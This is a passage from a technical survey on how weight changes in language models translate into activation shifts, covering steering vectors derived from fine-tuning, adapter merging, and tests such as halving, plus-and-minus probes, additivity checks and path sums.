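Averaging is a milder test of linearity than adding, however. In the chain of three weights, suppose one task raises w₁ by 0.2 and the other raises w₂ by 0.05. The model with averaged weights outputs 3 · 0.525 · 2.1 = 3.3075, while the average of the two models' outputs is 3.3. The gap of 0.0075 is a quarter of the interaction from adding the full changes, because the interaction is proportional to the product of the two changes and averaging halves each of them. Two models can therefore look almost linear when averaged,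 even if adding their full task vectors produces a noticeable interaction.

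## Replacing a weight change by one activation direction

Adding task vectors changes a model's weights, whereas activation steering keeps the weights fixed and usually adds the same vector at every token. If one such vector could reproduce the effect of a weight change, it would be easy to store, scale and combine with others. But the first-order estimate of that effect, J·ΔW·a, differs between inputs because both J and a depend on the text, so reducing it to one vector requires averaging over inputs.

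### The mean shift

Take M inputs, where each input is one token position in one text, and let e₁, e₂ and so on be the first-order estimates of the shift at a chosen layer. The mean shift is

m = (1/M)·Σ eᵢ

No other constant vector has a smaller total squared distance from the estimates. To prove this for any vector v, write eᵢ − v as (eᵢ − m) + (m − v), then square and sum:

Σ‖eᵢ − v‖² = Σ‖eᵢ − m‖² + M·‖m − v‖²

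The cross term, 2·(m − v)·Σ(eᵢ − m), is zero because deviations from a mean sum to zero. Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v = m.

The true shift δᵢ is the estimate plus the remainder rᵢ, so the error of the constant vector on one input is

δᵢ − m = rᵢ + (eᵢ − m)

The second term, eᵢ − m, is the variation across inputs. The average squared error is the average of ‖rᵢ‖² plus the average of ‖eᵢ − m‖², plus twice the average of rᵢ·(eᵢ − m). This last average can be positive or negative.

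Variation across inputs can cause a much larger error than the first-order approximation. In the chain of weights with a squared output, raising w₁ by 0.2 shifts the output for an input x by 1.89·x², and the first-order estimate is 1.8·x². For inputs of 1 and 2, the estimates are 1.8 and 7.2, with a mean of 4.5. Each estimate is about 5% below the true shift, but the mean is more than twice the true shift for the smaller input and only 60% of it for the larger one.

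Halving the weight change roughly halves the relative remainder, but it doesn't reduce the relative variation of the estimates across inputs, because the estimates and their mean are halved too. Averaging measured shifts instead of estimates doesn't help much either. The constant then includes the average remainder, but it still can't vary with the input.

The mean shift in the edited matrix's output is exactly ΔW·ā, where ā is the matrix's average input. Adding this vector to the output has the same effect as changing the bias, the constant vector that some layers add after multiplying by the matrix. The vector's effect on later layers depends on the text, so a shift that is constant at one layer generally varies between texts a few layers later.

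### Shifts that cancel

Suppose a rank-one edit to an attention output projection has u = (0, 0.5) and v = (1, 0), and the matrix receives the inputs (1, 3) and (−1, 3). The shifts are (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5). Their mean is zero, but the edit may still be very useful. If the second entry of the stream favours the answer "true", and the two inputs come from a true and a false statement respectively, the edit pushes both answers in the right direction. A constant vector pushes both answers the same way, so it helps one and hurts the other.

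The mean accounts for a share of the estimates' squared length equal to ‖m‖² divided by the average of ‖eᵢ‖². This share is zero in this example and 74% in the chain. For a large number of shifts of equal length, it equals the average cosine between them. For example, if such shifts on different texts have an average cosine of 0.3, the best constant vector accounts for about 30% of their squared length.

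### One gradient step as a steering vector

To test whether the shift from a useful weight change can steer a model, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko compared the mean shift with a standard steering vector, which is built without changing the weights. They took one gradient step on Qwen2.5-0.5B, using true and false statements based on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and computed the resulting mean shift at each layer. The steering vector was the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones.

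The cosine between the two vectors rose through the middle layers and peaked at about 0.58 in layers 19 and 20. Two unrelated directions in this model's 896-dimensional stream would typically have a cosine of about 0.03, although real activation differences tend to share some directions. At a cosine of 0.58, only about a third of either vector's squared length lies along the other.

The vectors agreed this well only at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, where the model's loss had responded roughly linearly in a separate probe. At 10⁻³ the agreement collapsed. Lengthening a plain gradient step doesn't change the direction of its first-order estimate, which suggests that the remainder caused the collapse.

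Adding the gradient-derived vector to the original model raised accuracy on held-out statements by up to 10 points. Over a range of strengths, its effect closely followed that of the vector built from 80 labelled pairs. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko stress that they tested one model on one task, and they don't claim that the two vectors are identical. The cosine compares two averages, so it doesn't measure how much the shift varies between statements.

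Experiments on a four-layer transformer with about half a million weights measured how many directions the activation shifts on individual examples occupied. The measure was a participation ratio, which is 1 when all the variation lies along one line and 10 when it is spread evenly over ten directions. For weight changes that helped the model relearn a forgotten task, the ratio was 1.7 at the embedding, 9.6 after the third layer, 2.4 after the fourth and 11.4 after the final normalisation. One vector can't describe shifts spread over ten directions, and it may fail even when the ratio is near 1, because two opposite shifts also lie along one line.

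### Vectors from random weight changes

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko ran a noisier version of the experiment, starting from random weight changes. They added Gaussian noise to copies of a model's weights, kept the copies that did best on a task, and averaged their activation shifts on separate examples into a vector. They chose the vector's layer and strength on the examples used to select the copies, and measured accuracy on a third set. As a control, they added a random vector of the same length at the same layer.

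They tested 14 combinations of model and task, using OLMo-7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, and report that the vector beat the control in 9. Their table shows the vector ahead in all 14, by more than two points in 9. The largest gain was 10.7 points, on BoolQ with the smallest Qwen model, but the random direction also gained 5.7 points there. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a nonspecific effect, such as correcting a general tendency to give one of the two answers.

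The side effects could be severe. For OLMo-7B, a 1.2-point gain on BoolQ came with an average loss of 17 points on the other tasks. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko say the transfer from weights to activations is real and often useful, but depends on the task and architecture.

### Differentiating with respect to adapter strength

*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) starts from trained low-rank adapters and gives each one an adjustable strength. With two adapters, the weight change is s₁·ΔW₁ + s₂·ΔW₂. The derivative of a layer's output with respect to s₁, at s₁ = s₂ = 0, is the first-order change in that output from applying the first adapter at strength 1. Averaging this derivative over many prompts gives a steering vector for the first adapter's behaviour. To combine behaviours, the method multiplies each steering vector by its adapter's strength and adds the results.

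They prove one bound for each of the two errors. For the remainder on a given input,

‖r‖ ≤ ½·‖s‖²·Σⱼ Cⱼ

where s lists the strengths and Cⱼ is the largest curvature of the layer's j-th output between zero and s, measured by the Frobenius norm of its matrix of second derivatives. The sum over outputs makes this bound loose. If all 4,096 entries of a stream vector are equally curved, adding their curvatures gives a number 64 times as large as combining them into a vector length.

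The bound on the variation is

average squared distance from the mean derivative ≤ L²·Q²/2

Here L is the largest distance between two inputs to the layer, and Q is the fastest rate at which the derivative changes as the input moves. The average squared distance of the derivatives from their mean is half the average squared distance between pairs of derivatives. No two derivatives can differ by more than L·Q, so the average squared distance from the mean is at most L²Q²/2. If the inputs are −1 and 1 and the derivative equals the input, then L = 2, Q = 1 and the bound is 2. The mean derivative is zero, so the actual average squared distance is 1.

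Second derivatives of the layer control both bounds, so Kunda and colleagues designed a way of merging adapters that penalises them. For two adapters, HeRD-Merging uses

ΔW = s₁·ΔW₁ + s₂·ΔW₂ + η·s₁·s₂·R

where R is a trained low-rank correction. They first train R so that the merged model's word probabilities match a blend of those from the separate adapters. They then keep R fixed and choose η to balance this match against curvature, variation of the derivative across prompts, and the size of the correction. With three adapters, there is one correction for each pair and one for all three.

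Since the correction contains the product s₁·s₂, it has no effect on the derivatives at zero. Kunda and colleagues therefore compute a separate steering vector for R and add it in proportion to s₁·s₂. The correction also disappears when only one behaviour is active, so it can't make the response to a single adapter more linear, and any advantage over simply adding the adapters must come from combinations of behaviours.

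The experiment tested three styles of answer: elaborate analogies, bullet points, and archaic, sophisticated language. A trained classifier judged 100 outputs for each of the eight on/off combinations of these styles. With vectors at a single layer, the requested styles appeared 46.4% of the time using HeRD-Merging and 42.6% using plain addition of adapters, averaged over three models. The best of five other steering methods reached 30.3%. These scores pool single styles with combinations, so they don't measure how much accuracy falls when several styles are active.

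Steering every layer is the fairest way to measure what the vectors lose compared with the weight changes, because the merged models also have adapters in every layer. Each layer's vector then represents only that layer's own adapters, so earlier changes are not counted twice.

| Model | Vector at one layer | Vectors at all layers | Merged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 81.2% | 92.4% |
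| Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 35.4% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0% | 34.3% | 68.5% |

The vectors reproduce most of the effect in Qwen, but half or less in Mistral and Gemma. The loss is greatest for analogies, which the merged weights produced 76.0% of the time in Mistral and 61.5% in Gemma, while the vectors at all layers produced them 0.3% of the time in both. For bullet points, the vectors reached 64.7% in Mistral and 56.9% in Gemma, compared with 93.8% and 93.2% for the merged weights. The shift that produces analogies may vary more between prompts, because an analogy has to fit its subject while a bullet point looks much the same whatever the question. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen's vectors produced analogies 66.0% of the time.

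The experiments measure answer styles and don't separate the remainder from the variation. They also can't show that penalising curvature caused the improvement over plain addition, because HeRD-Merging adds vectors trained for combinations, which could help even if the curvature were unchanged. Nearly all the improvement came from Qwen, where the single-layer score rose from 55.4% to 64.7%, while in Gemma it rose by 0.2 points.

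### Letting the shift depend on the input

Adding a vector that changes with the input can avoid the variation error. Adila and colleagues study when such an intervention can replace fine-tuning. In their first-order formulas for a gated MLP, a shift in the MLP's input acts through the same two terms as changes to the gate matrix and the up-projection, but it has no counterpart to ΔD·a, the contribution of a change to the down-projection. A vector added after the MLP can supply this term too. Adila and colleagues add the vector after the whole block, where the stream already contains the outputs of both attention and the MLP. An adapter there can respond to everything in the stream and also make up for changes in attention.

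To support this choice of site, they report that the MLP's output accounts for only 40–70% of the size of the block's output in a small Llama 3.2 model. This evidence is somewhat indirect, because an output's size needn't match how much it changes during fine-tuning. They also prove that a linear adapter after the block can closely imitate one after the MLP if the MLP roughly preserves which inputs are similar to each other.

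The adapter adds W₂·φ(W₁·h) to the stream at every layer, where W₁ and W₂ are small trained matrices and φ is either a nonlinear function or the identity. With rank 8 and φ as the identity, it came within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning on average across six benchmarks and trained about 0.04% as many parameters. The vector it adds depends on the text, so this result doesn't show that a constant vector would be enough.

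A version with one fixed vector per layer better shows how much accuracy is lost by using a constant. Its average accuracy was 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model. An input-dependent adapter of rank 1 came closer in three of the four models. The difference was largest for Gemma 3 1B on BoolQ, where the fixed vectors fell 9.1 points short and the rank-1 adapter only 0.2. Training could also set the fixed vectors to whatever values worked best, so they show what constants can achieve, and the mean shift of a particular weight change may achieve less.

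A linear adapter can't reproduce every weight change, even though the shift it adds depends on the input. For example, a block that outputs x + ReLU(x) maps inputs of −1 and 1 to −1 and 2. Doubling the weight on the ReLU changes these outputs to −1 and 3. A linear adapter after the block multiplies both outputs by the same factor, so it can't change the 2 to 3 while leaving the −1 unchanged. Adding the mean shift of 0.5 to both outputs gives −0.5 and 2.5, which are both wrong.

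Adila and colleagues say their equivalence is local and may fail for large changes. They note that their experiments combine a new site with steering at every layer, so the results can't fully separate the effects of the two. They mostly measured accuracy and the number of trained parameters, and did not examine side effects in any depth.

### From a steering vector to weights

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, go in the opposite direction and turn a steering vector into weight changes. They take the average output of a block on responses that have some property, such as refusing a harmful request, and subtract the average on responses that lack it. Each attention head's output projection, and each MLP neuron's vector of output weights, then receives a rank-one change

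ΔW = λ·v·kᵀ

where v is the steering direction, scaled to length 1. The direction k is Wᵀ·v, also scaled to length 1. Sun and colleagues prove that this choice makes the change in the component's output along v follow its existing output along v as closely as possible.

The component's original output along v is ‖Wᵀ·v‖·(k·a), and the edit adds λ·(k·a), so the edit multiplies that part of the output by 1 + λ/‖Wᵀ·v‖ and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose a head's output along v is 3 on one text and −1 on another, and the factor is 1.5. The edit changes these values to 4.5 and −1.5, which raises their mean by 0.5. Adding the constant steering vector 0.5·v would instead give 3.5 and −0.5, so on the second text it shifts the output in the opposite direction from the edit.

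The strength λ depends on g, the cosine between v and the component's output on its average input. Components with a small |g| are not edited. For the others, the edit strengthens the output along v if g is positive and weakens it if g is negative. With this rule, λ and k·ā always have the same sign, so the mean shift at every edited component points along v. Converting the vector to a weight change and then taking the mean shift therefore recovers the vector's direction, but the weight change also produces variation that was not in the vector. Many other weight changes would produce the same mean shift.

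Letting the shift vary with the input may be an advantage. Sun and colleagues report that, at equal performance on unrelated tasks, their edits beat the best steering baseline by 17.2% in resisting jailbreaks, 9.8% in truthfulness and 12.2% in shortening the model's reasoning. The edits for safety and truthfulness were mostly in a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning were spread over MLP neurons in many layers. The improvements could come from editing selected components, from making the shift depend on the input, or from both, and the comparison with ordinary steering doesn't separate these effects.

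### Whether the vector is what the weight change does

When a vector derived from a weight change reproduces its behaviour, this suggests, but does not prove, that the weight change works by adding that vector. The best evidence for this comes from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where vectors at all layers produced the requested styles 81.2% of the time, compared with 92.4% for the merged weights. Kunda and colleagues calculated these vectors from the derivatives of the adapters, without searching for directions that produce the styles, so the average first-order shift is probably related to how the adapters work.

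Behaviour is a weak test of a vector because behaviour usually depends on only a few directions. If an answer depends only on the first entry of the stream, the shifts (1, 0) and (1, 5) have the same effect on it, although their cosine similarity is 0.2. A vector could therefore reproduce a behaviour perfectly and still miss most of the activation shift.

The random weight changes tested by Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko provide the strongest evidence against the inference. In 11 of the 14 combinations, the steering vector improved accuracy more than the best weight change it came from. In six of them, the best weight change gained nothing on the held-out examples, but the vector gained between 0.8 and 5.5 points. These vectors can't just be reproducing the effects of the weight changes. Averaging over several weight changes may have removed noise, and the choice of layer and strength may have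 made the vector more effective than the original shifts.

A successful steering vector is therefore good evidence that its direction can produce the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the weight change relies on that direction. Subtracting the vector from the changed model's activations and checking whether the behaviour disappears would test this reliance. That test does not show how much of the activation shift the vector accounts for, which requires comparing the vector with the shifts on individual texts. This comparison matters most to someone using a monitor fitted to the original activations, because the monitor may depend on directions that have no visible effect on the model's answers.

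## Tests for choosing between calculation and measurement

Every test of the first-order estimate takes at least as much compute as measuring the shift directly, so testing is worthwhile only when someone will use the estimate many times. With 10,000 candidate edits, for example, one can test the estimate on 50 and then decide whether to trust it for the rest. All the tests compare a few runs on the same text, and each misses some kinds of error.

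### Halving the weight change

The simplest test is to apply the edit at full and at half strength, and compare the remainders, meaning the actual change in output minus the first-order estimate. Halving the edit halves the estimate, and should cut the remainder to about a quarter if it comes mainly from the second-order term. In the chain of weights with a squared output, raising w₁ by 0.4 changes the output by 3.96, with a remainder of 0.36. Raising it by 0.2 changes the output by 1.89, with a remainder of 0.09.

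These two shifts give the first-order estimate, e, without a derivative. If applying a fraction t of the edit shifts the activation by t·e + t²·q, then four times the half-strength shift minus the full-strength shift equals e. Here 4 · 1.89 − 3.96 = 3.6. The test takes three runs, with none, half and all of the edit applied. If a Jacobian-vector product gives a clearly different answer, then higher-order terms matter, ReLU crossings matter, or the code has a bug.

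A ReLU unit that crosses zero spoils the pattern. In the table, an edit lowers one unit's input by 0.4.

| Original input | Remainder, full edit | Remainder, half edit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.133 | 0.267 | 0.067 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.49 |

A ratio near one half means that the unit switches off almost at once, so the derivative has the wrong slope for nearly the whole edit at either strength. The unit that starts at 0.133 passes the test by coincidence. A second halving shows this, because a quarter of the edit no longer switches the unit off and the remainder drops to zero. In a layer with thousands of units whose inputs spread evenly around zero, the remainder again falls to a quarter when the edit is halved, because halving the edit halves both the number of units that cross zero and how far they overshoot.

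A ratio of a quarter describes how the remainder scales, but the remainder may still be too large to ignore. It was 9% of the shift in the first example. The result also applies only to the edit sizes tested. If a backup component switches on only when another component is removed, smaller edits won't reveal it. With very small edits, rounding error can hide the pattern because it doesn't shrink with the edit. Comparing the shift vectors themselves is stricter than comparing only their lengths, as Tarawneh's check of amplification at two noise levels does.

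Measurements on real models confirm that testing one size of disturbance is not enough. *Persistent Depth Ordering amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) disturbed Pythia models in the direction that skipping a block would shift the residual stream. Over pretraining, the output became slightly more sensitive to disturbances at a quarter of the full relative size, but less sensitive at three quarters and at full size. Patrawala and colleagues found that one layer's correction of the layer before it grows almost linearly up to twice the normal contribution, then begins to weaken.

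### The plus-and-minus probe

Running the network with +ΔW and with −ΔW splits the change in activation into odd and even parts. The odd part, which changes sign with the edit, is half the difference between the two results and includes the first-order estimate. The even part is the average of the two results minus the original activation, and it includes the second-order term. The test takes three runs, including one of the original network.

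Raising both w₁ and w₂ in the squared chain by 10% changes the output from 9 to 13.18, and lowering both by 10% changes it to 5.90. The odd part of the change is 3.64 and the even part is 0.54. The first-order estimate is 3.60, slightly less than the odd part, because the odd part also includes higher odd-order terms.

Those terms can be large. For example, an attention head may split its attention evenly between two positions, and an edit may change the score difference by 4 in either direction. The first position's share of the attention then goes from 0.5 to 0.98 or 0.02. The first-order estimate of the change is 0.25 · 4 = 1, about twice the true change of 0.48, but the even part is zero and so doesn't reveal the error. Repeating the probe at half strength does reveal it, because the odd part falls only to 0.38, whereas a linear response would have halved to 0.24.

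The probe can also raise false alarms. If a ReLU unit has an input of −0.1 and the edit lowers it by another 0.3, the output stays at zero and the first-order estimate is exact. The reversed edit switches the unit on, so the even part is 0.1. These false alarms matter more for fine-tuning than for random noise, where +ΔW and −ΔW are equally likely.

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko applied the probe to the loss of Qwen2.5-0.5B to locate the model's linear range under random weight noise. The odd part dominated at a noise scale around 0.0001. Above that, the even part dominated and random changes damaged the model. The range also differed by task. BoolQ and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation, had a band of scales with linear and convex directions. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, most directions were concave at every scale, meaning that the losses with +ΔW and −ΔW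 averaged less than the original loss.

They conclude that random search can find little improvement on a task like ARC-Easy. In a separate search with this model, the best weight change gained 4.7 points on BoolQ, 2.3 on HellaSwag and 1.6 on ARC-Easy. The order of these gains fits that conclusion, but three gains are weak evidence.

Curvature or an interaction in the loss doesn't imply the same in the activations, so a probe meant to help predict activations should be run on activations.

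The noise scale also does not apply to other kinds of weight change. Noise of 0.0001 on each of half a billion weights has a norm of about 2.2. A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 0.0001 has a norm of 0.0001 times the gradient's norm, which may be far smaller. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko appear to treat the noise scale and the learning rate as the same threshold when they explain why their gradient-derived steering vector failed at a learning rate of 0.001. Their explanation may be right, but a probe along the gradient step itself would be better evidence.

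### The additivity test

Four runs are enough to measure the interaction between changes in two layers: one with the original network, one with each change alone, and one with both changes. The interaction is a vector, the joint shift minus the sum of the separate shifts. Its length divided by the length of the joint shift is the relative error from adding the separate shifts.

With 32 changed layers, testing every pair takes 529 runs and testing every combination takes more than four billion. A first check, comparing the sum of the 32 separate shifts with the joint shift, takes only 34 runs but misses interactions that cancel. If layers 1 and 2 reinforce each other by 0.1 while layers 3 and 4 weaken each other by 0.1, the sum is right for the whole network but wrong for either pair. Testing random subsets of layers can reveal such interactions.

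The effects of two edits can add exactly even when neither effect is linear. For example, if an output is a² + b², and one edit changes a while the other changes b, the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects, however large the edits are. One can then measure each effect separately and add the results, even where the first-order estimate fails.

Hill (2026), in *SaturQ*, measured the loss for every combination of quantized and unquantized layers in a block of eight neighbouring layers, 256 in all, in each of four language models. Quantized layers had both weights and activations rounded to four bits. In Qwen3-0.6B, quantizing one layer raised the loss by 0.183 on average, but quantizing a second raised it by only another 0.022. The eight separate increases sum to about 1.46, more than four times the increase of about 0.33 from quantizing the whole block. In Llama-3.2-3B, the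 sum is about 1.7 times the whole-block increase.

Rounded activations seem to cause most of this failure. In three other sets of measurements on Qwen models, Hill predicted the damage from new combinations by adding the separate effects. The median error was 7–21% when only the weights were rounded, and 35–283% when only the activations were. Adding separate effects therefore worked fairly well for weight changes alone, so the large interactions are poor evidence about that case. Hill measured effects on the loss, so these results also don't show whether the activation shifts add.

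When there are too many layers to test every combination, one can sample random orders of the layers, as Zhao and colleagues do in *CoopQ* (2025) to estimate Shapley values. Each order of n layers takes n + 1 measurements. Hill applied this method to a 30-billion-weight Qwen model with 240 modules, and ten orders took 2,410 measurements. Smaller samples can be noisy. When Hill estimated average effects for 24 modules from 128 random draws, the median standard error was 28% of the estimate in one model and 75% in another.

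### Corrections and path sums

If the first-order estimate is off by a modest amount, a second-order correction may be enough. It adds ½·φ″(0), where φ(t) is the later activation with a fraction t of the change applied. For the two 10% increases, this adds 0.54 to the estimate of 3.60, giving 4.14 against a true shift of 4.18. Because φ″(0) is the curvature along the combined change, it includes the interactions between all pairs of layers.

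To estimate the curvature, run the network with a small multiple of the weight change added, then with it subtracted, in sufficiently high precision. Including the unchanged network, this takes three runs, one more than measuring the shift directly. A quadratic correction therefore saves work only when someone needs results for the same change at many strengths, such as when choosing how strongly to apply an adapter. *PEFT-Arena* (2026) scales fine-tuning changes in this way, but measures the results to find out whether a model has moved farther than its new task required. A quadratic correction could replace some of those measurements, but only at strengths where higher-order terms are small.

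A path sum can handle larger changes. It adds up derivatives along a route from the old weights to the new ones, using the identity

φ(1) − φ(0) = ∫₀¹ φ′(t) dt

The first-order estimate assumes that the slope φ′(t) stays at its starting value. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) uses the same identity to split the loss change from one training step into a first-order term and a remainder.

In practice, one computes the slope at a few points. For the two 10% increases, it is 3.60 at the start, 4.17 halfway and 4.79 at the end. The halfway slope alone is within 0.01 of the true shift. Simpson's rule, which weights the three slopes by 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6, gives the exact shift here. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) applied the rule to every training step of small image classifiers. They kept halving the interval until the error in the loss change was below 0.001 per step.

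The midpoint slope can be usefully checked against the average of the two end slopes. Here the average is 4.196, which is 0.019 too high, while the midpoint slope is 0.009 too low. For a smooth response with a small cubic term, the midpoint error should be about half as large as the error in the average and have the opposite sign. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) derives the same pattern for activation patching, in which researchers replace an activation from one text with the activation from another. On mirrored test sets, the two errors had opposite signs in 880 of 882 cases. This count excludes Gemma-2-9B, where the first-order approximation was less accurate because the model passes its logits through a curved function that limits their size.

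Each point on the path requires a Jacobian-vector product, which takes roughly as much computation as two to three ordinary runs. Eight points therefore take the equivalent of 16 to 24 runs, while measuring the total takes two. A path sum is worth the extra computation when someone wants to divide the total among weights or layers. *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2019) uses one for this reason. For a single number, such as the loss, reverse mode gives every weight's share at each point, so eight points take about as much computation as 32 runs at most.

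Re-linearising applies the change in steps and recomputes the derivative after each. If the steps are known beforehand, this is a path sum that uses the slope at the start of each interval. It takes as much computation per point as a path sum with better-placed points and is less accurate. In the example, one, two and four steps give 3.60, 3.88 and 4.03, so doubling the number of steps only halves the error. The method is more useful in a search like *WARP*'s, where each new derivative helps to choose the next step.

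### Dividing the total among layers

A path sum gives the same total along every route, because an activation on a fixed text depends only on the current weights. How that total is divided among the layers depends on the route. If w₁ changes first, its share is 1.89 of the 4.18 and w₂'s is 2.29. If w₂ changes first, the shares swap. Along the straight line between the old and new weights, each share is 2.09. The shares differ because each route divides the interaction between w₁ and w₂ differently, and nothing in the weights makes one division correct.

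A straight line is the most common route. *IG2* (2024) traces such methods to Aumann–Shapley theory, which covers how to share a joint cost. *Restoring without Forgetting* (2026) scores the weights of an image-restoration model using a straight line between two sets of weights. Counting some points on the route more than others also changes the shares. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), one schedule counts points near the start almost twice as much as the average point and points near the end almost not at all.

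Lan and colleagues instead followed the change in loss along the path the optimiser took and divided it among the layers. In a ResNet image classifier, weight changes in the first and last layers raised the loss overall, while those in all the other layers lowered it. Yet freezing the first layer did not improve the network, because the other layers then reduced the loss by less. A layer's share of the loss change therefore doesn't predict the effect of freezing that layer.

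Hill's results show the same limit. Hill moved the outputs of all modules from their original to their quantized values at the same rate and computed slopes at eight points to estimate each module's share of the damage. In two models, these shares ranked 24 modules much as their average effects in random combinations did, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.76. The shares' correlations with the effect of each module alone were lower, at 0.15 and 0.63. When only some modules were quantized, adding their shares underpredicted the damage, with median errors of 25% and 31% in the two models where Hill tested this.

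Undoing one layer's change and re-running the network is the better way to find the effect of undoing it. *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) does this gradually, moving one layer between its initial and final weights while the others keep their final weights. In the chain, undoing the change to w₁ this way removes 2.29, although making that change alone adds 1.89.

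### Fixed text and free generation

All these tests require both networks to process the same text. When each network generates its own continuation, the texts match only until the networks choose different tokens. After that, the difference between their activations at the same position reflects the different texts as well as the weight change. Even a tiny weight change can lead to different tokens. If the two highest logits are 5.00 and 4.99, a shift of 0.02 in their difference can reverse their order.

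Error rates for single tokens are not enough to predict whole answers. If the changed model picks a different token 1% of the time, independently at each position, only 13% of its 200-token answers will match the original's. But independence is doubtful, because a weight change acts at every position. Dufour and colleagues illustrate this with a model that should write A and then B, where random shifts in the logits leave a 60% chance of the right token at each step. If the shifts are drawn afresh for the second step, the model writes AB 36% of the time. If the same shifts apply at both steps, it does so only 20% of the time, because a shift that favours A at the first step also favours A at the second.

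To compare activations, one can feed the same saved text to both networks and subtract one network's activations from the other's at each position, as Dufour and colleagues did for logits in OLMo-3. Texts written by the original model may miss situations that only the changed model's choices lead to, so it makes sense to use texts from both. Comparing the networks at the first generated token requires no saved answer, because both have read only the prompt. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026), which adds noise to weights and studies the resulting naming errors, uses the distribution at that token for its spectral analyses.

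Behaviour has to be measured separately. At 4.2 to 6 bits per weight, Hill's method reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a quantized model's token probabilities and the original's by 11–23% compared with a standard method. But Hill notes that such reductions have not been shown to improve benchmark accuracy. One benchmark can also miss damage that another reveals. NVIDIA's quantized version of Qwen3.6-27B scored 90.8% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 90.0% for the original. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it scored only 67.2%, compared with 83.8% for the original.

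Derivatives can still be used with free generation. A sampled answer is either right or wrong, but the average score over all possible answers changes smoothly with their probabilities. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) differentiates this average using the policy-gradient formula from reinforcement learning and adds up the results along a path. The paper applies the formula to changes in activations, but it also works for weights. Estimating the average takes many samples. Near 50% accuracy, about 3,200 independent answers from each of two models are needed for a 2.5-point difference between them to reach two standard errors.

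Even with a fixed text, a good calculation may measure a narrower effect than the one of interest. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) found that path integration described an activation patch better within a fixed context, but the result still differed substantially from the effect of rewriting the question.

### Choosing a method

The table lists which method to use in common situations. A change counts as small if, at its actual size and on texts like those being studied, it passes the halving test and leaves an acceptable remainder.

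| Situation | Method | Conditions and checks |
|---|---|---|
| One change at a late linear site, such as the unembedding | Exact formula | The network doesn't use the matrix elsewhere, and no other weights change |
| Small change in one layer | First-order estimate | Halving test and plus-and-minus probe on sample texts; re-run the most important edits |
| Large fine-tuning change | Measurement on fixed text | Add a path sum only to divide the total among layers |
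| Changes in many layers | Sum of separate shifts if they pass the additivity test; otherwise measurement | Test random subsets as well as the full set; use estimates for the separate shifts only if each change is small |
| Free generation | Measurement of behaviour over many sampled answers | Compare activations separately, on fixed text |
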